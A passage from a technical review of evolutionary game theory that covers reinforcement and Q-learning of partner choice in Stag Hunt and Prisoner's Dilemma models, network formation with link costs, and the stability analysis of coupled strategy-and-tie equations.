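Hare hunters sort because of the visits they receive. Cleo hunts hare and gets 0.75 from every visit she makes, whoever her host is, so her own visits give her no reason to avoid stag hunters. But once the stag hunters have learned to stay away, all her visitors are hare hunters, and each visit adds 0.75 to her weight for that visitor. Her weights for hare hunters therefore grow both when she visits and when she hosts, while her weights for stag hunters grow only when she visits. If only visitors learned, her weights would behave like the Pólya urn in Friends I, and some random share of her visits would go to stag hunters forever.

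The two types sort at very different speeds. Ann's weight for hare hunters is constant while her total grows in proportion to time, so the share of her visits that go to hare hunters falls as $1/t$. Cleo's total grows by about 1.5 a round once the group has largely sorted: 0.75 for the visit she makes and 0.75 for the one she receives on average. If $S$ is her combined weight for all the stag hunters, she visits one of them with probability of about $S/(1.5\,t)$, and

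$$\frac{dS}{dt} \approx 0.75\cdot\frac{S}{1.5\,t} = \frac{S}{2t}$$

So $S$ grows as $\sqrt t$, and the share of her visits that go to stag hunters falls only as $1/\sqrt t$. The figures below are for five stag hunters and five hare hunters with initial tie weights of 1. They come from an approximation that replaces every random payoff with its average.

| | Stag hunter's visits that go to hare hunters | Hare hunter's visits that go to stag hunters |
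|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56% | 56% |
| After 100 rounds | 3% | 32% |
| After 1,000 rounds | 0.3% | 12% |

Skyrms and Pemantle later reported that simulations approach the sorted state rapidly. By this calculation, mainly the stag hunters should sort rapidly, and only they gain from sorting.

With forgetting, stag hunters still end up together. Hare hunters may end up visiting either each other or a single stag hunter forever. Settling on a stag hunter seems to be rare when forgetting is moderate. In simulations with ten players and $x = 0.1$, hare hunters almost always ended up visiting each other.

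### Hunting in threes

Pemantle and Skyrms also studied a three-player version, in which each player invites two others every day. A stag hunter earns 4 if all three hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare hunter always earns 3. If partners are random and a share $s$ of the population hunts stag, both partners hunt stag with probability $s^2$, so stag is the better choice only if $4s^2 > 3$, or $s$ above about 87%. This makes stag hunting even riskier than in the two-player game, where the threshold is 75%.

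Six stag hunters in a group of twelve found each other within tens of rounds. At a forgetting rate of 0.5, a stag hunter's chance of visiting a hare hunter usually fell below half a per cent within 25 rounds, and it did so within 50 rounds in all 1,000 runs. The same was true at rates down to 0.1. At a rate of 0.01 this took about 100 rounds, and at 0.001 about 200.

Hare hunters sorted more slowly, and heavy forgetting left some of them stranded:

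| Forgetting rate $x$ | Runs (of 1,000) with a hare hunter still meeting a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 384 |
| 0.4 | 217 |
| 0.3 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

A stranded hare hunter either invites the same two stag hunters every day or shares a single stag hunter with another hare hunter. The stag hunters never invite her back, so these ties grow more slowly than ties among hare hunters. If players forget slowly, the ties among hare hunters have time to become stronger. At $x = 0.5$, a short run of similar choices can lock a hare hunter into inviting stag hunters before that happens. She still earns 3 from her own invitation every day, so the loss falls on the hare hunters she would otherwise have invited.

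### When players copy the more successful strategy

Skyrms and Pemantle next let players switch strategy by imitation, while their ties went on changing by reinforcement. In every round each player had some probability $q$ of adopting whichever strategy had been most successful in the round before. The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds:

| Chance of switching $q$ | Initial tie weights | All hunt stag | All hunt hare |
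|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 or 0.01 | 1,000 | under 1% | not reported |

So with the same game and the same way of learning whom to visit, players usually ended up hunting hare when they copied quickly and stag when they copied slowly.

The approximation used above shows roughly how this works. Suppose again there are five of each type and players compare total earnings for the day. At first a stag hunter earns about 0.9 a day and a hare hunter 1.5, so anyone who reconsiders will tend to choose hare. Stag hunters catch up after about six rounds, and in a fully sorted group they earn 2 a day to the hare hunters' 1.5. Nearly half the stag hunters will have reconsidered within those six rounds if $q = 0.1$, but only 6% if $q = 0.01$. In the second case, most are still hunting stag when imitation starts to favour it.

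Initial tie weights of 1,000 make the ties change a thousand times more slowly, so stag hunters would need about 6,000 rounds to catch up. The runs lasted only 1,000 rounds, which explains why both imitation rates produced almost no stag hunting. If players also copied a thousand times more slowly, and the runs were long enough, stag hunting would presumably do well again, because the outcome depends on how fast players copy relative to how fast ties change.

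This ratio varies between real situations. Skyrms (2003) gives two examples in *Coevolution of Structure and Strategy*. Someone in a rigid organisation may have to adapt her behaviour to the people around her, while someone who moves to a new town wants to make new friends without changing her character.

Imitation also requires more information than reinforcement, because an imitator must see what others did and how much they earned. She can learn from the success of stag hunters she has never met, but copying their strategy doesn't change her ties. A former hare hunter keeps the tie weights she built up with other hare hunters, so many of her first visits will earn nothing.

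### When payoffs change both strategies and ties

In Skyrms and Pemantle's double reinforcement model, payoffs change both ties and strategies, as they did for Ann, Ben and Cleo in the worked example. Players don't copy each other. Two of the ten players start set on stag, with a weight of 100 for stag and 1 for hare. Two are equally set on hare, and the other six are undecided, with a weight of 1 for each.

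Skyrms and Pemantle varied the speed of tie changes relative to strategy learning by setting the initial tie weight for each other player at values from 0.001 to 10. Smaller initial weights make ties change faster without changing the speed of strategy learning.

They ran 10,000 trials of a million rounds each. As with imitation, fast-changing ties and slow-changing strategies favoured stag hunting, and the reverse favoured hare hunting, but the effect seems to have been less decisive. Their chart's scale stops at 50%, so neither all-stag nor all-hare can have occurred in more than half the trials at any setting. Wherever one was more common, some groups must have ended with neither.

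A group can stay mixed because hare hunters who visit each other don't gain by switching to stag alone. Suppose Ann and Ben hunt stag and visit each other every day, while Cleo and Dan hunt hare and visit each other every day. Ann and Ben each earn 2 a day, and Cleo and Dan each earn 1.5. An imitator in Cleo's place would switch to stag, but under reinforcement Cleo learns only from her own payoffs. If she tries stag while she and Dan visit each other, she earns nothing that day. If she hunted stag and visited Ann instead, she would earn 1 from that visit and nothing from hosting Dan, which is still less than 1.5. She and Dan would both earn more if they switched together.

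This division into two pairs is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A sorted group like this can be an equilibrium because hosts earn payoffs in this model. The network matters here even without learning, since hunting hare is Cleo's best choice only because Dan keeps visiting her. Skyrms and Pemantle overlooked such cases when they listed the equilibria of the whole game, in which a move consists of a partner and an action. Apart from mixed equilibria, they found only those in which everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare, on any network. They concluded that the network looks unimportant unless one studies how people learn.

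### Links that cost something

The imitation results are not directly comparable with Kandori, Mailath and Rob's prediction for random meeting, because that prediction depends on players making occasional mistakes and Skyrms and Pemantle's imitators make none. Once the last stag hunter has switched, no stag hunter is left to copy, so the group hunts hare for ever. The percentages therefore measure how often a mixed group reaches each uniform state first.

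Economists have added partner choice to long-run models. Their players choose the best reply to what the others did last time, with a small chance of a mistake, rather than learning by reinforcement. *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Watts and Jackson, 2001) models the network as a graph in which every link lowers each of its two players' payoffs by $k$ per round. Both players must agree to form a link, but either can cut it. In each round, one randomly chosen pair reconsiders whether to be linked, and one randomly chosen player reconsiders her action.

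With the Stag Hunt payoffs used here and a group of at least six, their results depend on the link cost $k$. If $k$ is between 0 and 0.75, both all-stag and all-hare persist as mistakes become rare. If $k$ is between 0.75 and 1, only all-stag persists, because a link between hare hunters costs more than it yields. The prediction of universal hare hunting would return if the payoff from even a failed stag hunt exceeded $k$, because everyone would then link to everyone else, which is much the same as random meeting.

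All-stag can persist when players can cut links, because a change of convention no longer requires many mistakes at once. Under random meeting, about three quarters of a group of hare hunters would have to try stag by mistake at the same time for the group to switch, while the opposite switch requires about a quarter of the group to make a mistake. If players can cut links, two hare hunters who both try stag by mistake can keep the link between them and drop the rest. Other players can then join them one mistake at a time. Hare hunters can start a group among stag hunters in the same way, so neither convention has the advantage.

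A fixed network can also remove the advantage of hare hunting. In Watts and Jackson's example, four players form a star and the outer players care only about what the centre does, so one mistake by the centre can change the convention from stag to hare or from hare to stag.

In the model of *Network Formation and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2003), a player can form a link without the other's consent, but each link she forms carries a deduction from her payoff. If the deduction is small, everyone ends up choosing the risk-dominant action (here hare), and if it is large, the efficient one (stag). The result also holds when both players must propose a link or when the other player can refuse it.

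*Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination* (Staudigl and Weidenholzer, 2010) attributes the difference to timing. In Watts and Jackson's model, players revise either a link or an action, while in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's they can change their action and all their links in one step. In the latter model, once there are enough stag hunters, every hare hunter who gets a chance to revise will immediately switch to stag and link to them.

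How many are enough depends on the cost of a link. In Staudigl and Weidenholzer's version, only the player who forms a link earns anything from it. With $k$ below 0.75, a hare hunter links to everyone and earns $0.75-k$ from each link. A stag hunter links only to other stag hunters and earns $1-k$ from each. In a large population, hunting stag is therefore better when the share of stag hunters exceeds

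$$\frac{0.75-k}{1-k}$$

This is three quarters when links are free and one half when $k = 0.5$. Above that cost, it takes fewer mistakes to establish stag hunting than to end it, so stag hunting prevails in the long run.

Staudigl and Weidenholzer also found that stag hunting can win when linking costs are low, provided that players can have only a few links. A hare hunter with ten free links earns 7.5, and a stag hunter earns more as soon as eight others hunt stag, even in a population of thousands. They proved that the efficient action always wins if each player can link to fewer than half of the others. With the payoffs used here, the limit is about two thirds. Skyrms and Pemantle's players are in a similar position because each makes one visit a day and so needs only one good host.

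Limiting links can leave players worse off, even when it secures the efficient convention, because it also reduces the number of meetings. In one of Staudigl and Weidenholzer's examples, 101 players with unlimited links earn 400 each at the inefficient convention. A limit of 75 links per player would secure the efficient convention, but each player would then earn at most 375.

### Free visits, group size and starting weights

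A stag hunter in these reinforcement models loses nothing when a hare hunter visits her, because there is enough time for every meeting. Skyrms and Pemantle called this a weakness of the model, since in reality such a visit would waste her time. In the group of five stag hunters and five hare hunters, about a quarter of a stag hunter's visitors are still hare hunters after 100 rounds.

One way to allow for this is to compare earnings per meeting instead of per day. By the same approximation, stag hunters then need a little over 20 rounds, instead of six, to catch up. With $q = 0.1$, about 90% of them would have reconsidered by then, so quick imitation would favour hare hunting even more strongly. With $q = 0.01$, only about 20% would have reconsidered, and stag hunting should still have a good chance. Free visits therefore strengthen the result but don't seem essential to it.

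Group size has a similar effect, because ties change more slowly in a larger group if every tie weight starts at 1. In a group of 100, stag hunters would need about 50 rounds to catch up on daily earnings. Even with $q = 0.01$, about 40% of them would have reconsidered by then, almost as many as with $q = 0.1$ in the small group. Imitation that is slow enough for ten people may therefore be too fast for a hundred, unless the modeller lowers the initial weights. A later section compares how fast strategies and ties change on large graphs, where players rewire their links.

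The initial number of stag hunters matters too. A lone stag hunter never earns anything, so she has no rewards to learn from and gives nobody a reason to copy her. Two stag hunters in a group of ten have only about a 21% chance of meeting on the first day. Skyrms and Pemantle reported double reinforcement simulations for only one starting mix, which included two players who hunted stag about 99% of the time. If all ten players began undecided, a player who had found a good partner could not count on her to hunt stag again the next day.

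## From Q-learning to equations for strategies and ties

The Stag Hunt approximations above replaced every random payoff with its average. Galstyan and colleagues did this systematically for Q-learners who choose both a partner and an action, and obtained two equations for how ties and strategies change together. Kianercy and Galstyan later used these equations to work out which networks are stable. The derivation is short, but some of its steps don't hold for an ordinary Q-learner.

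### From values to choice probabilities

An option in this model is a partner together with an action. With three players in the Stag Hunt, Ann has four options: stag with Ben, hare with Ben, stag with Cleo and hare with Cleo. Player $x$ keeps a value $Q_{xy}^i$ for playing action $i$ with partner $y$, and chooses that option with the Boltzmann probability

$$\pi_{xy}^i = \frac{e^{Q_{xy}^i/T}}{\sum_{z,k} e^{Q_{xz}^k/T}}$$

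If $A^{ij}$ is the payoff to action $i$ against action $j$, the option earns on average

$$R_{xy}^i = \sum_j A^{ij}\,\pi_{yx}^j$$

Mutual choice enters the equations through $\pi_{yx}^j$, the probability that $y$ chooses $x$ *and* plays $j$. Summed over $j$, these probabilities equal $y$'s tie probability for $x$, which is usually less than 1. If Ben chooses Ann one time in ten, choosing him gives her a tenth of the game's payoff, and if he never chooses her, it gives her nothing.

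Each update moves $Q$ a share $\alpha$ of the way towards $R$. When $\alpha$ is small, time can be treated as continuous:

$$\dot Q_{xy}^i = \alpha\,(R_{xy}^i - Q_{xy}^i)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula and differentiating shows that the probability of an option grows in proportion to how much faster its value rises than the player's values do on average:

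$$\frac{\dot\pi_{xy}^i}{\pi_{xy}^i} = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\dot Q_{xy}^i - \sum_{z,k}\pi_{xz}^k\,\dot Q_{xz}^k\Big)$$

The values themselves can now be eliminated. By the Boltzmann formula, $Q_{xy}^i$ equals $T\ln\pi_{xy}^i$ plus a number that is the same for all of the player's options, and this number cancels. If one unit of time is $T/\alpha$ updates, what remains is

$$\frac{\dot\pi_{xy}^i}{\pi_{xy}^i} = R_{xy}^i - \bar R_x - T\Big(\ln\pi_{xy}^i - \sum_{z,k}\pi_{xz}^k\ln\pi_{xz}^k\Big)$$

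where $\bar R_x$ is the player's average reward. The first two terms are the replicator equation: an option gains ground if it earns more than the average.

The last term is the entropy term, which pulls the probabilities back towards equality. If Ann chooses one option 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, this term makes the favourite's probability shrink at a rate of $0.58\,T$ and each of the others grow at a rate of $1.36\,T$. The term vanishes as $T$ goes to zero. When $T$ is positive, the process can rest only where every player chooses with Boltzmann probabilities based on the true average rewards. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Players in it still make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) also describes the whole equation as an ordinary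 replicator equation for a game with slightly altered payoffs.

### Separating partners from actions

Galstyan and his co-authors then make the usual assumption that a player uses the same mixture of actions with everyone, so that each option's probability is her tie probability $c_{xy}$ times her action probability $p_x^i$:

$$\pi_{xy}^i = c_{xy}\,p_x^i$$

They substitute this into the equation above. Summing over partners gives an equation for actions, and summing over actions gives one for ties:

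$$\frac{\dot p_x^i}{p_x^i} = \sum_y c_{xy}c_{yx}\sum_j A^{ij}p_y^j - \bar R_x - T\Big(\ln p_x^i - \sum_k p_x^k\ln p_x^k\Big)$$

$$\frac{\dot c_{xy}}{c_{xy}} = c_{yx}\sum_{i,j}A^{ij}p_x^i p_y^j - \bar R_x - T\Big(\ln c_{xy} - \sum_z c_{xz}\ln c_{xz}\Big)$$

In the first equation, player $x$ uses an action more often if it earns more than her average. The product $c_{xy}c_{yx}$ is the chance that she and player $y$ choose each other, so the partners she meets most often have the most influence on what she learns to do. In the second equation, her tie to $y$ grows if choosing him earns her more than her average. Because of the factor $c_{yx}$, choosing even the best possible partner earns her little if he seldom chooses her. Each equation also has an entropy term, which evens out her actions in the first and her ties in the second.

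Since a failed meeting has a payoff of zero, the results also depend on whether the other payoffs are above or below zero. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing in an ordinary replicator equation, but here it changes how meeting someone compares with being left alone. If every meeting has the same positive payoff, players seek each other out, and if that payoff is negative, they do best to choose somebody who won't choose them back. Kianercy and Galstyan therefore include a separate payoff for isolation, which can be lower than the payoff from a bad game.

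### Three players and a threshold of 1/4

In the simplest example of Galstyan and colleagues, three players always use the same action and every meeting pays each of them 1. Only the ties change. Let $u$ be the probability that Ann chooses Ben, $v$ that Ben chooses Cleo and $w$ that Cleo chooses Ann. Ben then chooses Ann with probability $1-v$, and Ann's two possible partners differ in value by $(1-v)-w$. Her tie equation becomes

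$$\dot u = u(1-u)\Big[\,1-v-w+T\ln\frac{1-u}{u}\,\Big]$$

and the equations for $v$ and $w$ have the same form. The even network, with $u=v=w=1/2$, is always a rest point. To see whether it is stable, write $u = 1/2+\epsilon_1$, $v=1/2+\epsilon_2$ and $w=1/2+\epsilon_3$, and keep only terms of first order. The factor $u(1-u)$ becomes 1/4 and the logarithm becomes $-4\epsilon_1$, so

$$\dot\epsilon_1 = -T\epsilon_1 - \tfrac14(\epsilon_2+\epsilon_3)$$

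and likewise for the other two.

Suppose first that all three lean the same way round the circle, Ann towards Ben, Ben towards Cleo and Cleo towards Ann, so that $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=\epsilon_3$. Nobody's extra attention is returned, and the lean decays at rate $T+1/2$, even without exploration. Now suppose that Ann leans towards Ben and he leans towards her, which means $\epsilon_2=-\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3=0$. This lean grows at rate

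$$\tfrac14 - T$$

Every small deviation is a combination of the circular kind and of mutual leanings like this one, so the even network is stable only if $T > 1/4$. Below that, any slight mutual preference grows. With $T=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a lean of one percentage point becomes ten points in about 60 updates. Even at $T=1/4$, a player who valued one partner at 1 and the other at 0 would choose the better one 98% of the time, so choice isn't very random at that temperature.

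The threshold scales with the payoff, so for three players it is $r/4$ when each meeting has payoff $r > 0$. For $n > 3$ players and a payoff of 1, the same calculation gives $1/(n-1)$. The threshold is higher for four players (1/3) than for three (1/4) because four players can all pair off.

If meetings have a negative payoff, mutual leanings die out and the circular lean can grow instead. The even network is then stable only if $T$ exceeds half the size of the loss. Galstyan and his co-authors find this in rock–paper–scissors with a penalty for ties. Without exploration, their players end up in a circle where everyone chooses someone who chooses somebody else, so nobody ever has to play. With open doors, bad meetings instead made the network even, because players could not avoid being visited.

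### What the product form leaves out

With a single action, the product assumption costs nothing. With two, the full equation usually destroys the product form as soon as learning starts. The form lasts only if the growth rate of every option is the sum of one part that depends on the partner and another that depends on the action. The entropy term satisfies this, because $\ln(c\,p)=\ln c+\ln p$. The reward generally doesn't. If $p_y$ is the probability that partner $y$ plays the first action, the first action earns more than the second by

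$$c_{yx}\,(a\,p_y+b)$$

where $b$ is its advantage against a partner who plays the second action and $a+b$ its advantage against one who plays the first. The product form survives only if this amount is the same for all partners.

For example, Ann plays the Stag Hunt with Ben, who always hunts stag, and Cleo, who always hunts hare. All tie probabilities are 1/2. With Ben, stag earns Ann 0.125 more than hare on average, and with Cleo it earns her 0.375 less. Under the full equation, she starts learning to hunt stag with Ben and hare with Cleo. Under the coupled equations, she has one rule for both, so she responds to the average of the two differences, $-0.125$, and hunts hare more often even with Ben.

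The coupled system is therefore a projection of the full equation. At each instant it keeps the rates at which Ann's overall probabilities of choosing each partner and each action change, but discards any dependence forming between her choice of partner and her choice of action. Summing over partners and over actions gives the correct rates at an instant when the product form holds, but the form has to be imposed again to continue.

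Both papers acknowledge that this can remove equilibria. Suppose two players who meet to dance each earn 1 if one leads and the other follows, and nothing otherwise. The full model has an equilibrium in which Ann leads with Ben, Ben leads with Cleo, Cleo leads with Ann, and each player chooses the other two equally often. This is impossible if each player has one fixed role, because at least two of the three would have the same role and would earn nothing when they met.

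The assumption can also change which states are stable. If the three dancers start with even ties and choose their roles by tossing a coin, a meeting is worth 1/2 on average. Linearising the coupled equations as before shows that this state is stable if $T$ is above 1/8. Under the full equation it is stable only if $T$ is above 1/4, because any pair that begins to divide the roles will reinforce that habit. When $T$ is between 1/8 and 1/4, the dancers therefore keep tossing coins under the coupled equations, while players who could treat each partner differently would settle into roles.

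The assumption matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns a higher reward with every partner, and players without exploration learn to defect whether or not they can treat partners differently. But it still rules out reciprocity between particular partners. Kianercy and Galstyan also consider a separate strategy for every partner unrealistic, because it would demand too much memory and attention. They suggest that people have a few strategies for different types of partner, and that the equations could be extended to this case.

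### Averages and individual runs

The derivation also uses the average reward $R$ as if a player could observe it. But in a single round, Ann either meets Ben and gets a payoff or doesn't meet him and gets nothing. Galstyan and his co-authors justify using the average by assuming that players meet many times between updates.

A less obvious assumption is that *all* values move towards their average rewards, including those of options the player hasn't tried. In ordinary Q-learning only the value of the chosen option changes. The average change is then

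$$\alpha\,\pi_{xy}^i\,(R_{xy}^i - Q_{xy}^i)$$

and the extra factor $\pi_{xy}^i$ prevents the step in which the values dropped out. According to Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, the derivations of 2003 on which this literature builds already contained the assumption without stating it. Kaisers and Tuyls traced the discrepancy to it in 2010. They kept the equations and changed the learning rule, dividing the learning rate by the probability of the chosen option, up to a limit. A player who tries something one time in ten then takes steps ten times as large when she does. This is frequency-adjusted Q-learning.

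The equations also describe players who learn in large batches, keeping their choice probabilities fixed for many rounds and then updating each option they tried using its average reward. This fits the assumption of many meetings between updates, provided the batches are long. Goll and colleagues cite good agreement for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and poor agreement for shorter ones. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) covers the cases in between by multiplying each update by the chance that the option occurs at least once in the batch. If choices are independent and the batch has $B$ rounds, this chance is $1-(1-\pi)^B$. For an option chosen 1% of the time, it is 1% with one round per batch, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

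Goll and his co-authors compared the older equations with runs of ordinary Q-learning in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with $T=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$. The equations predict that both players will settle at a cooperation rate of about 23% within a few hundred rounds. When players also counted expected future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.8, one pair appeared after a million rounds to have settled on mutual cooperation. Cooperation broke down after about two million rounds, and the pair eventually went into permanent oscillations. While the players cooperated, they tried defection so rarely that their estimate of its value, which was far too low, hardly changed.

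When players gave future rewards no weight (a discount factor of zero), the runs took different paths from those the equations predict but ended near the predicted rest point. This case is more relevant here because Kianercy and Galstyan's learners don't look ahead. The threshold of 1/4 also holds for small learning rates. In an even network of three, each player chooses both partners equally often, so the missing updates halve the speed of all learning without moving the point of instability.

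Far from the even network, however, the equations' timing can be badly wrong. Suppose Ann values Ben at 1 and Cleo at 0, with $T=0.1$. She chooses Cleo about once in 22,000 rounds. If Cleo now starts choosing Ann every round, the equations raise Ann's value for Cleo at once. An ordinary Q-learner would take about 22,000 rounds on average to choose Cleo, and with $\alpha=0.01$ the first successful meeting would raise the value only to 0.01. Q-learners may therefore stay with their old partners long after the equations predict a switch.

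For additive reinforcement with mutual choice, the link between average equation and random process is firmer. Kious and Tarrès write $x_{ij}$ for a tie's share of the total weight in the group and $x_i$ for the sum of player $i$'s shares. If everyone is always available, the average equation is

$$\dot x_{ij} = x_{ij}\Big(a_{ij}\,\frac{x_{ij}}{x_i x_j} - H\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the payoff from a meeting and $H$ the expected payoff of the whole group. This is again a replicator equation. It already allows for the fact that players learn only from meetings that take place, and their convergence proof concerns the random process itself. Such a proof is possible because the accumulated weights make each new payoff matter less, so the noise fades. With a constant learning rate the noise never fades, and Q-learners can be knocked out of a state that the average equation calls stable.

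### Tests on simpler models

Neither paper on the coupled equations compares them with simulations of individual Q-learners. Such comparisons exist mainly for models whose network is fixed or changes by a set rule. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) studies Q-learning on random networks with fixed links. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) derives an equation for how Q-values are distributed across a population and tests it on four kinds of fixed random graph. It leaves adaptive networks as a possible extension.

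In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) do let the network change, but their players imitate more successful neighbours instead of learning from their own payoffs. The weight of each tie quickly moves to the average cooperation level of its two players. Russell et al. prove that, in the limit of a very large population, everyone ends up cooperating to the same degree. In a simulated group of 11, where cooperation cost 1 and gave each neighbour 5, this common level was higher than on a fixed network with equal ties between all players. When the benefit was less than about three times the cost, the changing network made little difference. The model assumes that ties between cooperators strengthen, so it cannot show whether players would learn to form such ties.

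The closest test for reinforcement learners comes from Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Their players use policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly in the direction that recent rewards favour. They learn only what to do. A fixed rule decides whether they keep a partner, for instance only if both have just cooperated. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth $b$ and defecting always adds $c$. With two rounds per episode, the average advantage of cooperating is

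$$b\,\mathrm{Var} - 2c$$

where Var is the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Cooperating costs $c$ in each round, but in the first it gives a player the chance to keep a partner who has just cooperated. Such a partner is better than a random replacement only if some players cooperate more than others. Since the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, $b$ must be more than $8c$ (the paper gives the weaker condition $b>4c$), though longer episodes relax this. Oddly, keeping a partner only after *both have defected* gives the same advantage over two rounds. Under that rule, a player who defects risks being stuck with another defector.

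They then added a noise term for the randomness of actions and meetings and compared the resulting equation with 30 simulations of 1,000 players each. The equation closely matched the simulations under all four switching rules they tried. With $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, cooperation grows in the average equation only if the variance is above about 0.067. The players in the main comparison started with a variance of 0.05, so the average equation predicts that cooperation would decline at first. Yet under both rules that favour cooperation, a cluster of cooperators formed alongside a cluster of defectors, both in the simulations and in the equation with noise.

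Noise can even create the necessary variety. When all players started with the same 50% probability of cooperating, a higher learning rate gave more weight to their random experiences, so their strategies diverged until some of them formed a cooperative cluster. But the equation with noise fitted the simulations less well at these higher learning rates.

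## Which networks those equations make stable

A rest point of the coupled equations is a plausible outcome of learning only if a group that starts near it stays near it. Small deviations from a rest point grow or shrink exponentially, at rates given by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of the equations' first derivatives. The rest point is unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part, and the group returns to it after every small disturbance if all the real parts are negative. In these models, a zero eigenvalue usually marks a direction in which deviations neither grow nor shrink. Kianercy and Galstyan carried out this analysis for three players with two actions, at first without exploration ($T = 0$).

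### Four equilibrium networks

They found four kinds of network that can be Nash equilibria:

| Network | Who chooses whom | Stable when $T = 0$? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pair | Ann and Ben always choose each other, and neither chooses Cleo | Yes, if playing pays more than isolation and Cleo does not tempt Ann or Ben away |
| Star | Ben and Cleo always choose Ann, who divides her choices between them | Yes, if playing pays more than isolation |
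| Uniform | Everyone chooses each of the others half the time | No |
| No returned ties | Ann chooses Ben, Ben chooses Cleo, Cleo chooses Ann | Yes, if isolation pays more than playing |

In the isolated pair, nothing Cleo does earns her anything, so she has no reason to change whom she chooses or how she would play. The pair lasts as long as neither member gains by turning to her. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 2, and suppose Ann and Ben both defect. If Cleo cooperates with probability $q$, a meeting with her is worth $2+2q$ to Ann. If Cleo chooses Ann with probability $c$, Ann prefers Ben as long as

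$$c\,(2+2q) < 2$$

When Cleo divides her choices evenly, this holds unless she always cooperates. When she always chooses Ann, even a slight tendency to cooperate is enough to attract Ann. Cleo then starts to have meetings, learns to defect, and becomes an outer member of a star with Ann at the centre. (Kianercy and Galstyan's text gives the condition as $4q < 2$, which leaves out how often Cleo chooses Ann and what Ann earns when Cleo defects. The condition above follows from their eigenvalues.)

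In a star, Cleo never chooses Ben, so he gains nothing by choosing her and stays with Ann even if Ann seldom chooses him. Ann earns the same from Ben as from Cleo, so any division of her choices between them is a rest point. As her share for Cleo approaches zero, the star turns into an isolated pair.

### Defection and coordination

Without exploration, the equation for the probability $p_x$ that player $x$ cooperates is

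$$\frac{\dot p_x}{p_x(1-p_x)} = \sum_y (a\,p_y+b)\,c_{xy}c_{yx}$$

The bracket is the advantage of cooperating over defecting against player $y$. With the payoffs used here it equals $p_y - 2$, which lies between $-2$ and $-1$. A player's cooperation therefore declines as long as she meets anyone, and every player with a returned tie ends up defecting. Only a player who never meets anyone, like Cleo in the isolated pair, can keep cooperating.

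Mutual choice lets a cooperator avoid defectors, but it does not make cooperation more rewarding than defection for these learners. Ben may turn away from Ann after she defects, but she does not look ahead, so the prospect of losing him does not deter her. The same players would also defect on a fixed network. Learning whom to meet gives them more meetings, as in Kious and Tarrès's model.

In the coordination game that Kianercy and Galstyan study, two stag hunters get 6 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Players who meet can both settle on stag or both settle on hare, depending on their initial strategies and ties. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag two times in five, but learning does not lead players to it.

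### Why mixing fails without exploration

Suppose Ann and Ben meet every round and each hunts stag with probability 2/5, which makes stag and hare equally good replies. If Ann's probability rises slightly, stag becomes the better reply for Ben. He hunts stag more often, which gives Ann a reason to do the same. In hawk–dove, the deviations go in opposite directions. If Ann fights more, Ben learns to yield, and Ann then learns to fight still more.

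Kianercy and Galstyan prove the instability using the trace of the Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries. These entries measure how a change in a player's own strategy affects that strategy's growth rate. At the mixed equilibrium they are all zero, because a player does not play against herself and both of her actions earn the same. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which therefore sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Kianercy and Galstyan conclude that at least one must be positive unless all are zero.

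This overlooks a third possibility, that all the eigenvalues could be purely imaginary, in which case small deviations may circle the rest point without growing or shrinking. This happens in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) note in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that periodic orbits surround the mixed equilibrium of that game when $T = 0$.

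The conclusion still holds for the games here, because Ann's influence on Ben equals his influence on her. When all players use the mixed equilibrium strategy $p$, both influences are $p(1-p)\,a\,c_{xy}c_{yx}$. The matrix is therefore symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. If they sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one is positive. *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) uses this reasoning for fixed networks and extends it to players whose payoffs differ in size. Under the paper's conditions, a state is unstable whenever two neighbours both mix, even if everyone else plays a pure strategy. The paper contrasts this with hawk–dove in a single well-mixed population, where the mixed equilibrium can be stable because hawks also meet other hawks and so limit their own growth.

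The proof for the uniform network needs the same correction. If a meeting pays $r$ more than isolation, the earlier growth rates for the ties among three players are $r/4$, $r/4$ and $-r/2$ at $T = 0$. They sum to zero, but they are real and at least one is positive for any nonzero $r$, so the uniform network is unstable.

### When players avoid each other

Whether players seek or avoid each other depends on the isolation payoff, the value of being alone. The papers give it inconsistent signs. *Adaptive Agents on Evolving Networks* (Kianercy, Galstyan and Allahverdyan, 2012) penalizes a player whenever her chosen partner refuses to play, and adds the size of this penalty to every game payoff. This is correct, because a player who meets a partner avoids the penalty. The 2013 paper calls the same quantity a payoff and states that it should be subtracted, but then adds it, so some of its stability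 conditions have the wrong sign. In every case, the condition should be that playing gives a higher payoff than isolation.

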